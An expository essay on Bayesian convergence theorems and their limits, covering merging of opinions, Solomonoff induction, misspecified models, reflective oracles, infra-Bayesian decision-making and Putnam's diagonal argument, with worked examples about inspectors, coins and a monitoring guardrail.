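QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open economics course, proves the theorem through the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the true probability of the data so far divided by the learner's. From the learner's point of view Zₙ is a martingale, and it converges to a limit Z. On almost every sequence that the true process produces, this limit is finite and greater than zero. The lecture then shows that

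dₙ = (the learner's expected value of |Z − Zₙ|, given the data so far) / 2Zₙ.

The two distributions can disagree about the future only if the likelihood ratio is still expected to change. As n grows, the expected remaining change goes to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number, so dₙ goes to zero.

An example based on Hutter's discussion of universal hypotheses shows how much the condition matters. Suppose a supplier has eliminated faults, and an inspector has tested 1,000 components and found them all sound. If her prior was uniform over fault rates from 0 to 1, she gives the next component a 99.9% chance of being sound, but only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be sound. However long she tests, she assigns zero probability to faults never appearing. If she had instead put half her prior weight on a fault rate of exactly zero, then after the same 1,000 tests she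 would give a 99.95% chance that the next 1,000 will all be sound and a 99.9% chance that faults will never appear.

The uniform prior gives "no fault ever appears" probability zero from the start, although it is certain to be true. The theorem's condition fails, and dₙ stays at 1. Her forecasts for the next component still converge to the truth. A prior with some weight near the truth is therefore not enough to guarantee that a system will come to judge claims like "this will never cause harm" correctly.

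The theorem also applies to two learners who see the same data, with each learner's distribution serving as Q in turn. A QuantEcon lecture simulates a sceptic who initially expects 11% heads from a coin and an optimist who expects 89%. Neither rules out anything that the other considers possible, so each expects their opinions to merge. In a run of 600 flips of a coin with a 65% chance of heads, dₙ between them falls from 0.99 to 0.23, and their final forecasts for the next flip differ by 1.1 percentage points. By the lecture's approximation, dₙ would take about 340,000 flips to fall to 0.01, while the gap between their forecasts for the next flip would take about 690.

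The two learners can agree with each other and still both be wrong about the whole future. If the chance of heads is exactly 65%, the long-run share of heads will almost surely be exactly 65%, but both learners give that event probability zero because their priors are continuous. So each learner's total variation distance from the true process stays at 1, even as the distance between the two learners shrinks.

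### A floor under the truth's posterior

When another hypothesis agrees with the true one for ever, the posterior on the truth need not approach one. A fall towards zero could do a great deal of damage, but Bengio and colleagues prove that this is unlikely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the truth never falls below δ times its prior.

The proof follows the inverse of the posterior, W. At each step, the posterior on the truth is multiplied by μ(x)/ξ(x), where x is the new observation and both probabilities take the past into account. W is therefore multiplied by ξ(x)/μ(x). Since x occurs with probability μ(x), the expected new value of W is

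sum of μ(x) · W · ξ(x)/μ(x) = W · (sum of ξ(x)) ≤ W,

where the sums run over all observations that are possible under μ. The sum of ξ(x) can be less than one because the learner may also give some probability to observations that cannot happen. A sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its present value is called a supermartingale.

The inspector's first test can be used to check this. The true fault rate is 30%, and she gives that rate a prior weight of 0.3, so W starts at 3.33. She predicts a fault with probability 24%. If the component is faulty, W falls to 2.67, and if it is sound, W rises to 3.62. The true probabilities of these outcomes are 30% and 70%, so the expected value of W after the test is still 3.33.

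The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. To prove this, we stop the process the first time it reaches λ. Stopping cannot raise its expected value above W₀, and that expected value is at least λ times the probability of reaching λ.

Here W₀ is 1/w, so setting λ = 1/(δw) makes the probability that W ever reaches λ at most δ. W reaches λ exactly when the posterior on the truth has fallen to δw, which proves the claim. If a true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.3, the inspector can be 99% confident that its posterior will never fall below 0.003, however long she tests.

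The example of two hypotheses that differ only on the first symbol shows that this floor is nearly the highest possible. The truth had a prior weight of 10%, so for δ = 1% the floor is 0.1%. With probability 1% the first symbol is a 1, and the posterior on the truth then stays at 0.11% forever. Bengio and colleagues prove that the gap between this posterior and the floor can be made arbitrarily small by giving the truth a small enough prior weight.

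Unlike a bound on total error, the floor applies at every moment of the run, including during a rare, high-stakes decision, which is why designers of cautious predictors and guardrails build on it. But it can be very low. With a truth of 100 bits and δ = 1%, it is about 8 × 10⁻³³. A truth with so little weight remains among the learner's hypotheses but has almost no influence on the posterior predictive.

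### Slow convergence on a constant sequence

Solomonoff's predictor can take an extraordinarily long time to become permanently confident, even when every symbol is a zero. After n zeros, the probability it gives to a 1 comes mainly from the hypothesis "n zeros, then a 1". The shortest program for this hypothesis has to specify n, which takes about K(n) bits, so the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is roughly 2^(−K(n)).

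For most n, the predictor's uncertainty is at most about 1/n, because most numbers have no description much shorter than their digits. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Suppose a 40-bit program can print 10^(10^10), which has ten billion zeros. The predictor's uncertainty at that position rises to about one in a trillion, compared with around 2^(-33 billion) at a typical position nearby.

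The sum of all these doubts is finite, as the error bound requires, but the time until the doubt stays below 2^(−k) for good grows faster with k than any computable function. By then we must have passed every number that a program of about k bits can print, and the largest such number grows this fast by the same reasoning that makes the "busy beaver" numbers uncomputable. Predictors with limited computing power have correspondingly milder versions of the problem.

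Some alignment researchers see this as a warning about systems that learn to imitate a source of good judgment, such as a human overseer. Failures might become rarer as training continues, making the system look more reliable, but it could still fail when it enters a new kind of situation. Because it is hard to know when learning is complete, these researchers conclude that the source should remain available for the system to consult.

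This is an argument by analogy. On the constant sequence, the predictor gives some probability to a change that never comes, but far too little to make it choose the wrong symbol. Whether trained networks fail in a similar pattern is an empirical question. The example does show that a long record of shrinking error is not proof that the error will stay small.

### Incomputability and the choice of machine

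No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. To calculate its probabilities exactly, a program would have to determine which other programs will eventually produce output, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Leonid Levin found a slightly larger class of hypotheses for which a program can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below. The estimates only rise towards the correct values, but the program cannot calculate the remaining error. Each prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so an estimated prediction can be too high or too low.

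In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that the ideal predictor's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". On this view, the ideal predictor is a standard that practical methods should approximate as closely as their resources allow.

A second difficulty is that program length depends on the machine. The program for "always 0" may be shorter than the one for "ten zeros, then always 1" in one programming language and longer in another. After ten zeros, predictors based on these two languages could make opposite forecasts. Hutter answers that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. If this program takes 1,000 bits, the limit on total KL error rises by at most 693. Each predictor also dominates the other, so by the reasoning of Blackwell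 and Dubins their forecasts eventually merge.

Each reply is reasonable on its own, but a recent philosophical objection holds that they cannot both succeed. It starts from a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, one can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. This sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and output the less probable symbol. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Its squared error is therefore at least 0.25 at every step, whereas Solomonoff's predictor has a finite total error on the same sequence.

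Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then they don't satisfy the merging theorem's condition of absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that when one learner's distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to another's, the first learner must give positive probability to polarisation, in which their total variation distance tends to 1 as they see the same evidence. The influence of the chosen language or approximation method may therefore never disappear.

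Convergence can be relied on to make the choice of machine harmless only for the incomputable predictor, which nobody can build. Computable approximations lose the general guarantee of convergence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots would restore agreement, but only by ruling out some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's approach was meant to avoid.

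A defender could answer that the learner's real prior is still the ideal one, and that the approximations only estimate its probabilities. But then a physical machine would have a prior that it cannot compute, and it is unclear what would make this true of any machine.

The dilemma rules out a universal guarantee for any machine. It does not show that practical approximations will diverge, and weaker guarantees still hold. For example, if a learner uses only hypotheses that a computer can evaluate within a fixed time, the ln(1/w) bound holds for every truth in this smaller class. Putnam's sequence always lies outside the class, because producing the sequence involves running the learner. This gap matters most when something in the environment can calculate the learner's predictions and act against them, as a capable adversary might.

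## What happens when the true hypothesis is missing

Nearly every guarantee so far has required the learner's hypotheses to include the truth, or something very close to it. Putnam's construction shows that no learner on a real computer can meet this condition in every world. Practical models usually violate it in simpler ways, such as by assuming that noise is equally strong everywhere.

### The nearest available hypothesis

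When the inspector's list omitted the true fault rate, her posterior concentrated on the listed rate nearest to it in KL divergence. On average, each observation shifts the log odds between two false hypotheses by the difference between their divergences, so the posterior eventually favors the nearer one whatever the prior odds. Berk (1966) proved a similar result for whole families of hypotheses in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under fairly strong restrictions on the family, the posterior concentrates on what Berk called the asymptotic carrier, the set of hypotheses nearest the truth in KL divergence among those the prior allows.

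The carrier can contain several hypotheses, and the posterior need not settle on any of them. Suppose a learner watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two possible chances of heads, 20% and 80%, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Over time, this difference almost surely takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the favoured hypothesis keeps changing for ever. After 10,000 flips, there is a 96% chance that the learner favours one of the two hypotheses by more than 1,000 to 1. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* discusses a coin of this kind and treats the learner's confidence in a false model as an unattractive feature of Bayesian scientific inference.

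*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. Its two main conditions resemble Schwartz's. The prior must put enough weight on hypotheses whose divergence is close to the minimum, and the class must not be too complex. The paper measures complexity by the number of convex sets of distributions needed to cover the hypotheses at each distance from the one nearest the truth. If both conditions hold for a shrinking distance εₙ, almost all the posterior weight ends up within a fixed multiple of εₙ of that nearest hypothesis. If εₙ shrinks like n^(−1/3), for example, a thousand times as much data makes this distance ten times smaller.

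Misspecification can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve through noisy measurements can wrongly assume that the noise is normally distributed and still converge to the right curve. The nearest hypothesis has the wrong noise distribution but makes the right average prediction.

Their theorem still assumes independent data. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaces that assumption with a weaker one. For each hypothesis, the average shortfall in log-likelihood per observation, relative to the truth, must converge to a constant h. Under further conditions, the posterior density of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its h minus the smallest h in the class. The posterior probability of any set of hypotheses whose h values stay above that minimum tends to zero.

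Shalizi's example is a sequence in which ones come in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of zeros of any length. The learner considers every Markov chain of finite order, meaning every rule that predicts the next symbol from the last k symbols for some k. None of these rules is exactly right, because once a run of ones is longer than k, the last k symbols don't show whether the count so far is odd or even. The best rule with k = 1 has an h of about 0.144, the best with k = 2 has about 0.087, and the best rule's h approaches zero as k grows. The theorem then implies that the posterior keeps moving to rules with larger k and never settles on one.

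The theorem is hard to use as a safety guarantee, however, because several of Shalizi's conditions concern the prior and the true process together. A designer who doesn't know the true process cannot check those conditions. Shalizi writes that conditions on the prior alone do not seem to be enough, at least with his techniques.

### Near on average and wrong in a rare context

KL divergence averages over everything the learner sees, so a hypothesis can be very near the truth overall while being badly wrong about a situation that seldom arises. Suppose a monitoring system stores one yes-or-no outcome per record. In ordinary records, the outcome is harmless and as random as a fair coin. One record in a thousand comes from a rare context in which the outcome is whether an action caused harm, and half of these actions do. The learner has two hypotheses:

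| Context | Share of records | True chance of "yes" | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

Hypothesis A is wrong only in the rare context, so its divergence from the truth per record is

0.001 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99)] ≈ 0.001 × 1.614 ≈ 0.00161.

Hypothesis B is wrong only in the ordinary context:

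0.999 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.56) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.44)] ≈ 0.999 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.00725.

A's log-likelihood rises relative to B's by an average of about 0.00563 per record, so after 10,000 records A's likelihood is typically about e^56 times B's. The exponent has a standard deviation of about 15 across runs, so B almost never has the higher likelihood.

If the learner starts with equal weights, its initial estimate of the chance of harm in the rare context is 25.5%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action. After 10,000 records, including about five harmful ones, the estimate has fallen to 1% and the guardrail allows the action, so more data has made the system more dangerous. This happens whenever the rare context makes up less than about 0.45% of the records. Above that share, B is the nearer hypothesis.

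A weaker form of the bound on total error still holds when the true hypothesis is missing, but it gives no protection here. The learner's total log loss is the sum of −ln of the probabilities it gave to what happened. Because dominance holds for every hypothesis in the class, true or not, this loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of any hypothesis with prior weight w. In the example, the learner's total loss is therefore at most ln 2, or about 0.7, more than A's. A loses only 0.0016 per record more than the truth, so an engineer who watched the average loss would see an excellent predictor.

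A third hypothesis that agreed with A in ordinary records and with B in the rare context would soon beat both, leading A by a factor of about e^16 after 10,000 records. But someone would first have to include a hypothesis that treats the rare context separately, which is hard when nobody has thought of that context.

### When the posterior misses even the nearest hypothesis

The theorems of Berk, Kleijn and van der Vaart, and Shalizi all depend on conditions that can fail in problems that look ordinary. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004; journal version 2007) presents a classification problem in which a Bayesian learner never comes to predict as well as the best classifier in its class, however much data it sees.

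Each record has a label, 0 or 1, and an infinite list of binary features. Classifier j predicts that the label equals feature j. Classifier 0 errs on a share μ of records, and each of the others errs on a larger share, μ′. The others are all correct on "easy" records. On "hard" records, in the simplest version, each of their features is an independent coin flip.

Let μ be 20% and μ′ be 35%, so that 70% of records are hard, and consider 10,000 records. A bad classifier gets all 7,000 hard records right with probability 2^(−7,000), so one of the first 2^7,000 or so classifiers will probably have done so by luck. If the prior weight of classifier k falls roughly like 1/k, this lucky classifier has a prior penalty of about 7,000 bits. The good classifier has almost no prior penalty but makes about 2,000 errors, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.722 bits per record, or 7,219 bits in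 total. Apart from smaller corrections, the lucky classifier's total is around 200 bits lower, so the posterior favors it even though it will misclassify 35% of new records. It makes errors as data accumulate, but by then another classifier has made none.

Grünwald and Langford prove that the same thing happens when the learner takes a weighted vote of all classifiers instead of choosing one. When μ is 20%, which gives the largest gap their construction allows, the learner's error rate can come arbitrarily close to 36.1%. They also prove an upper bound on the Bayesian learner's long-run average error. If the best classifier errs on 5% of records, for instance, the bound is about 29%.

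The good classifier here is the nearest hypothesis in KL divergence and has plenty of prior weight. The failure comes from the standard way of turning classifiers into probability distributions, which assumes, incorrectly in this problem, that the best classifier is equally likely to err on every input. Grünwald and Langford note that a simple non-Bayesian rule, which minimises an upper bound on each classifier's error, does converge to the best error rate.

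That construction is artificial, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports similar behaviour in simulations of linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. About half of the records, chosen by coin flips, are "easy", meaning that every input and the output are exactly zero. In the rest, 50 inputs vary independently, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The learner averages over 51 models. The first uses no inputs, the second uses only the first input, the third uses the first two, and so on up to all 50. All of the models wrongly assume that the noise has the same variance in every record.

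The nearest hypothesis uses four inputs, with the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, and has the smallest squared error in the class. But the posterior favoured models with many more inputs, and for the first 100 records the average squared error was about three times the best attainable. The learner was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It recovered at larger sample sizes, but took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs. They take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that the learner would never recover with unlimited inputs. When they gave the noise the same variance in every record, standard Bayesian learning did very well with either 50 or 100 inputs.

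This result occurs because a mixture of bad hypotheses can have lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. Regression lines with many inputs and little noise all predict an output of zero when the inputs are zero, so the mixture's predictions are rightly confident for the easy records. For other records the lines give different predictions, which makes the mixture rightly uncertain. No single hypothesis in the class can vary its confidence in this way. Bayesian updating favors these lines because their mixture does well in log loss, even though their average estimates the output poorly. The bound on log loss limits the learner's total disadvantage against the best hypothesis after 1,000 records to about 21, up to a constant, but its squared error can still be very high.

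Grünwald and van Ommen repair the learner by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η.

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by going through the data in order. For each candidate value and each i, it updates on the first i records and measures how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict record i + 1. It keeps the value with the smallest total loss. A posterior whose hypotheses predict well only when averaged together scores badly on this test, so SafeBayes lowers η. In a version of the problem with polynomial curves and 100 records, it chose a value of about 0.4 and removed most of the overfitting. In the main simulations, it needed about twice as many records as it did when the model was correct, as expected when half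 of the records carry almost no information. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian methods did not work.

An earlier theorem by Grünwald supports the repair, but only under the strong condition that no hypothesis assigns an outcome more than a fixed multiple of the probability that another assigns it. Normal distributions violate this condition, so the theorem does not cover the simulated regressions. It also applies to the average of all posteriors so far, not to the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause similar failures needs further study.

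Even when SafeBayes works perfectly, it leads the learner to the nearest hypothesis. In the rare-context example, that hypothesis is A, so the guardrail would still allow the harmful action.

### A learner inside the world it predicts

A learner's hypothesis class can also lack the true hypothesis because the learner is part of the world it is trying to predict. An exact hypothesis about that world would have to describe the computer that runs the learner and every person and machine that reacts to the learner's outputs.

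Game theorists met this problem in studying players who learn about one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered repeated games in which each player chooses the best response to her beliefs about the others' strategies. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) defines this to mean that the learner's distribution equals *a* times the true one plus 1 − *a* times some other distribution, for some *a* greater than zero. This holds whenever the truth has positive prior weight, and the players' forecasts then merge with the truth by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under these conditions play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

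Giving both players a grain of truth at once is difficult. Two firms might, for example, use pricing programs that try to predict each other, where each program's hypothesis class contains every rival program that answers within one second. To choose a price, each program has to run all of these candidates, which takes far longer than a second, so neither program is in the other's class. Raising the limit to an hour does not help, because the calculation then takes far longer than an hour. If the class contains every computable rival, the programs' own calculations become incomputable, and they are again outside the class.

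*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proposes a way to avoid this circularity. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

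This freedom to answer at random avoids the liar's paradox. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time and no half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is a case where the oracle may answer at random. *Reflective Oracles* proves that there is a single oracle that can answer all such questions consistently.

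Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class contains every environment that a machine with access to the oracle can simulate. Such a machine can also compute the best policy for a Bayesian learner over this class, so the class includes environments that contain other Bayesian learners of the same kind. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that each learner has a grain of truth even when the others are just as powerful.

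*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to games whose rules the players do not know, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

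These theorems show that agents can predict one another without logical contradiction. They do not guarantee a real machine a grain of truth, because a machine that must answer by a deadline has to use guesses that may still change. The class also excludes anything more powerful than the oracle machines. Realizability therefore remains an assumption for a deployed system surrounded by people and other AI systems.

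### Adding hypotheses later

A designer who cannot list the true hypothesis in advance could let the learner add new hypotheses as people think of them. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into open-minded Bayesianism. The learner reserves some prior weight for a "catch-all", which stands for every hypothesis nobody has formulated yet. Each new hypothesis gets its prior from this reserve, and its posterior follows from how well it fits the data so far.

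If people eventually stop proposing hypotheses and the truth is among those proposed, the learner becomes an ordinary Bayesian with a correct class, and de Heide points out that the classical merging theorem then applies. But nobody will know when to stop, and Sterkenburg and de Heide (2022) prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that an endless supply of new hypotheses can prevent convergence even when the class already contains the truth.

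The danger comes from hypotheses that people tailor to past results. Suppose a fair coin has produced 100 results, and the class already contains the fair-coin hypothesis, which gave those results a probability of 2^(−100). Somebody then proposes "exactly these 100 results, then heads with probability 90%", which gives them a probability of 1. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior 2^50 times smaller than that of the fair coin, its posterior is 2^50 times larger, so the learner expects heads with probability 90%. After about 70 more flips, the fair coin's posterior has typically caught up, but by then somebody may have proposed another hypothesis that fits every flip so far. Even if the priors of these new hypotheses halve each time, so that their total never exceeds the reserve, the learner's predictions will still go wrong infinitely often.

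In Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair, a new hypothesis gains no weight for fitting data the learner has already seen. The learner treats it as if it had assigned those data the same probability that the learner itself did. The hypothesis therefore starts with only its share of the reserved weight and can gain more only by predicting new data well. Under this rule, once the true hypothesis is in the class, the learner's forecasts for the next observation almost surely converge to the true probabilities, however the new hypotheses depend on the data.

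The drawback is that a new hypothesis gets no credit for explaining old data, even when the explanation is good. If a correct hypothesis enters with odds of a million to one against it and gains 0.082 per observation on its best rival, it needs about 170 observations to reach even odds. That delay is modest. The theorem's more serious limitation is that it applies only after somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, and it gives no reason to expect that anybody will.

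### Hypotheses about part of the world

A more general repair is to use partial models, which make predictions only in some situations and copy the learner's own prediction elsewhere. This extends the idea of treating a hypothesis as if it had agreed with the learner in the past. Learning theorists call such models specialists or sleeping experts.

Let S be a specialist with prior weight w. By dominance, the probability that S gives to the whole sequence is at most 1/w times the learner's. In every round where S copies the learner, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out of the comparison. This leaves

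learner's log loss on S's rounds ≤ S's log loss on those rounds + ln(1/w).

The inequality does not assume that any hypothesis is true, and it applies to the rounds that S covers, however rare they are. Suppose we add to the monitoring system a specialist that assigns harm a 50% chance in the rare context and copies the learner elsewhere. It starts with a weight of 1%, and hypothesis A has the other 99%. The specialist's log-odds against A rise by about 1.614 with each rare record, so it reaches even odds after about three of them, or roughly 3,000 records in all. The learner's estimate of the chance of harm in that context then keeps rising towards 50%.

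Adding many specialists loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of each specialist's weight. If the prior has to cover a million possible contexts, and each specialist gets a weight of about one in a million, the right one reaches even odds after about nine rare records. Four or five of those records would involve harm, so this approach is useless against a catastrophe that must not happen once, though it is acceptable for a fault that the system can survive several times.

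A partial model can also leave some probabilities unspecified. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, such as all those under which every second symbol is a 1. This hypothesis does not constrain the other symbols, which might come from a process too complicated for the learner to describe. Kosoy proves that if the true distribution satisfies any of a countable list of incomplete models, a suitable forecaster's predictions come to satisfy that model too. This convergence is weaker than that in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and it does not extend to all questions about the infinite future.

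*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) addresses a related gap. An ideal Bayesian immediately knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses, but a real machine has to work them out and may need probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The paper treats these probabilities as prices in a market. Each trader is a program that follows a fixed strategy for buying and selling statements and runs in polynomial time. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

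A trader does not need a theory of everything, because it can bet on one kind of statement and ignore the rest. If the market priced a million distant digits of π as if sevens were unusually common, a simple trader could profit by betting against sevens, so the prices must eventually correct the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, that its probabilities converge, and that in the limit they are logically consistent. The inductor also learns to give high probability to provable statements that follow a recognisable pattern, long before anybody could prove them one by one.

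These guarantees are all asymptotic. The theorems do not bound the number of mistakes the market makes before a trader corrects it, and the algorithm in the paper is far too slow to run. But the result shows that a machine can have convergence guarantees without containing a complete and correct description of the world.

### Sets of probabilities and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends incomplete models from prediction to decision-making. In its basic form, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which statisticians call a credal set. The learner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the distributions in that set.

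In the monitoring example, suppose that acting in the rare context is worth 1 if it causes no harm and −10 if it does, and that not acting is worth 0. Under hypothesis A, the expected value of acting is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, which favors acting. The true expected value is −4.5. An incomplete hypothesis could be that ordinary records behave like a fair coin and that the chance of harm in the rare context is anywhere from 0 to 1. This hypothesis is true, though less specific than A. Under it, the worst-case value of acting is −10, so the learner does not act.

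Performance guarantees in this field are usually regret bounds, which limit how much total reward the learner loses compared with a standard. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) proves such bounds for a variant of the bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown but fixed distribution of outcomes. In Kosoy's version, each option has an unknown credal set, and an opponent may choose a new distribution from that set in every round. The standard is the reward that the best option guarantees against such an opponent.

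For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For example, if the regret after N rounds were at most 10√N, the average would be at most 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Regret grows even more slowly when the best option is better than the rest by a clear margin. Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that some of the dependence on the size and shape of the problem is unavoidable.

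*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of decisions, in which the opponent may react to everything that has happened so far. Its upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes can be learned with regret that grows like N raised to some power below one. The paper does not address whether a computer could run the method in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation robust bandits require, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than standard methods when judged by their worst-case performance.

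These bounds replace realizability with a weaker condition, that some credal set in the class contains the true process. A designer can always satisfy it by including the set of all distributions. But against that set, every option guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so every learner meets the standard, even a reckless one. A narrower set gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to exclude the truth. The learner was safe in the rare context because its hypothesis left the chance of harm there open. If the designer had been confident enough to cap that chance at 2%, the worst-case value of acting would have been 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78, and the learner would have acted.

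## Philosophical objections to convergence theorems

Even where a convergence theorem applies, philosophers disagree about how far it justifies a belief that someone holds today. The debate goes back to the 1930s, when Hans Reichenbach defended induction by appealing to convergence in the long run.

### The long-run objection

A learning rule that converges to the truth would still converge if we replaced its first 10,000 answers with nonsense. The altered rule matches the original on every later answer, so it has all the same asymptotic properties. A proof of convergence therefore gives no reason to trust the original rule's 10,000th answer more than the nonsense that replaced it. The same is true of the ten-billionth answer, since the nonsense can last for any finite number of answers.

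A Bayesian learner cannot replace her early answers so freely, because updating ties them to her later ones. But a strange prior has much the same effect. Suppose an inspector starts with a uniform prior over fault rates, while her colleague starts as if he had seen a million faulty components. Both of their forecasts converge to the true rate, whatever it is. After 1,000 sound components in a row, the inspector gives the next one a 0.1% chance of being faulty, and her colleague gives it 99.9%. He will need about a million sound components before his forecast falls to 50%.

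One reply is that convergence is necessary for a good method, though not sufficient. Requiring it rules out the learner who puts all her weight on one fault rate, as well as Freedman's priors, which seem to exclude nothing but lead to a false hypothesis. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends this "forward-looking" way of judging a prior by the posteriors it would lead to. It cites Simon Huttegger's outline of how requiring convergence could support a controversial constraint on priors.

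The reply is correct, but the colleague passes the convergence test too, so faulting him requires another measure. Total log loss over a finite sample is one such measure. Over those 1,000 sound components, his is about 7,900 and the inspector's is about 7. The long-run objection does not apply to bounds on total loss, because nonsensical early answers add to the total.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

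Rudolf Carnap hoped to define, by formal rules, how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no numerical definition could do this adequately. Sterkenburg writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine and gave a proof that there cannot be one.

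The proof shows that no machine can both be computable and eventually predict well on every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Predicting well here means at least giving the correct next symbol a probability above one half. For any computable machine, the procedure we discussed with Solomonoff's predictor builds a computable sequence on which the machine fails to do this. At each step, the procedure runs the machine on the symbols so far, then writes a 1 if the machine gives a 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise.

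The sequence can be simple. A learner with a uniform prior over the chance of a 1 predicts a 1 with probability (number of ones + 1)/(number of symbols + 2). Her first forecast is 1/2, so the procedure writes a 0. Her second is 1/3, so it writes a 1. Her next two forecasts are 1/2 and 2/5, so it writes another 0 and another 1. The sequence continues to alternate forever, but the learner never detects this obvious pattern because all her hypotheses treat the symbols as independent.

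She could put half her prior weight on the hypothesis that the symbols alternate in this way. Her first forecast then drops to 1/4, so the procedure writes a 1, which refutes the new hypothesis. It then writes a 0, followed by 0, 1 repeated forever. Every repair creates a new computable machine, which the procedure also defeats.

For Bayesian methods, the argument shows that any prior a computer can evaluate gives probability zero to some computable sequence, because the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half with each new symbol. No such prior is neutral between all the worlds that a computer could simulate. A Bayesian who wants to learn must therefore start with some assumption about the world, and no theorem about updating can supply it.

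The argument applies to every computable method of prediction, so it does not show that Bayesian methods are worse than others. It is consistent with Doob's theorem, whose exceptions may include any sequence with prior probability zero. It also gives no reason to expect failure in ordinary cases, since most natural processes do not calculate a learner's predictions and then do the opposite.

Putnam's critics could give up the demand that the method be computable, as Solomonoff's incomputable mixture does. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats this approach as an attempt to meet two weaker demands of computability, and argues that a generalised form of Putnam's argument defeats it too. Another response is to let people add hypotheses as they think of them, an idea that *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* traces to Putnam and Abner Shimony. But if a program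 generates the new hypotheses, the whole system is again computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Whose probability is one?

Let P be a learner's prior over infinite sequences, and let H be any hypothesis that the whole sequence would settle. The standard theorem is then

P(the posterior of H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1.

The P outside the brackets is the same P that generates the posterior. If a coin lands tails forever, a learner who was certain that it was fair will never come to believe that it always lands tails. But she also assigned probability zero to this failure, so the theorem still holds for her.

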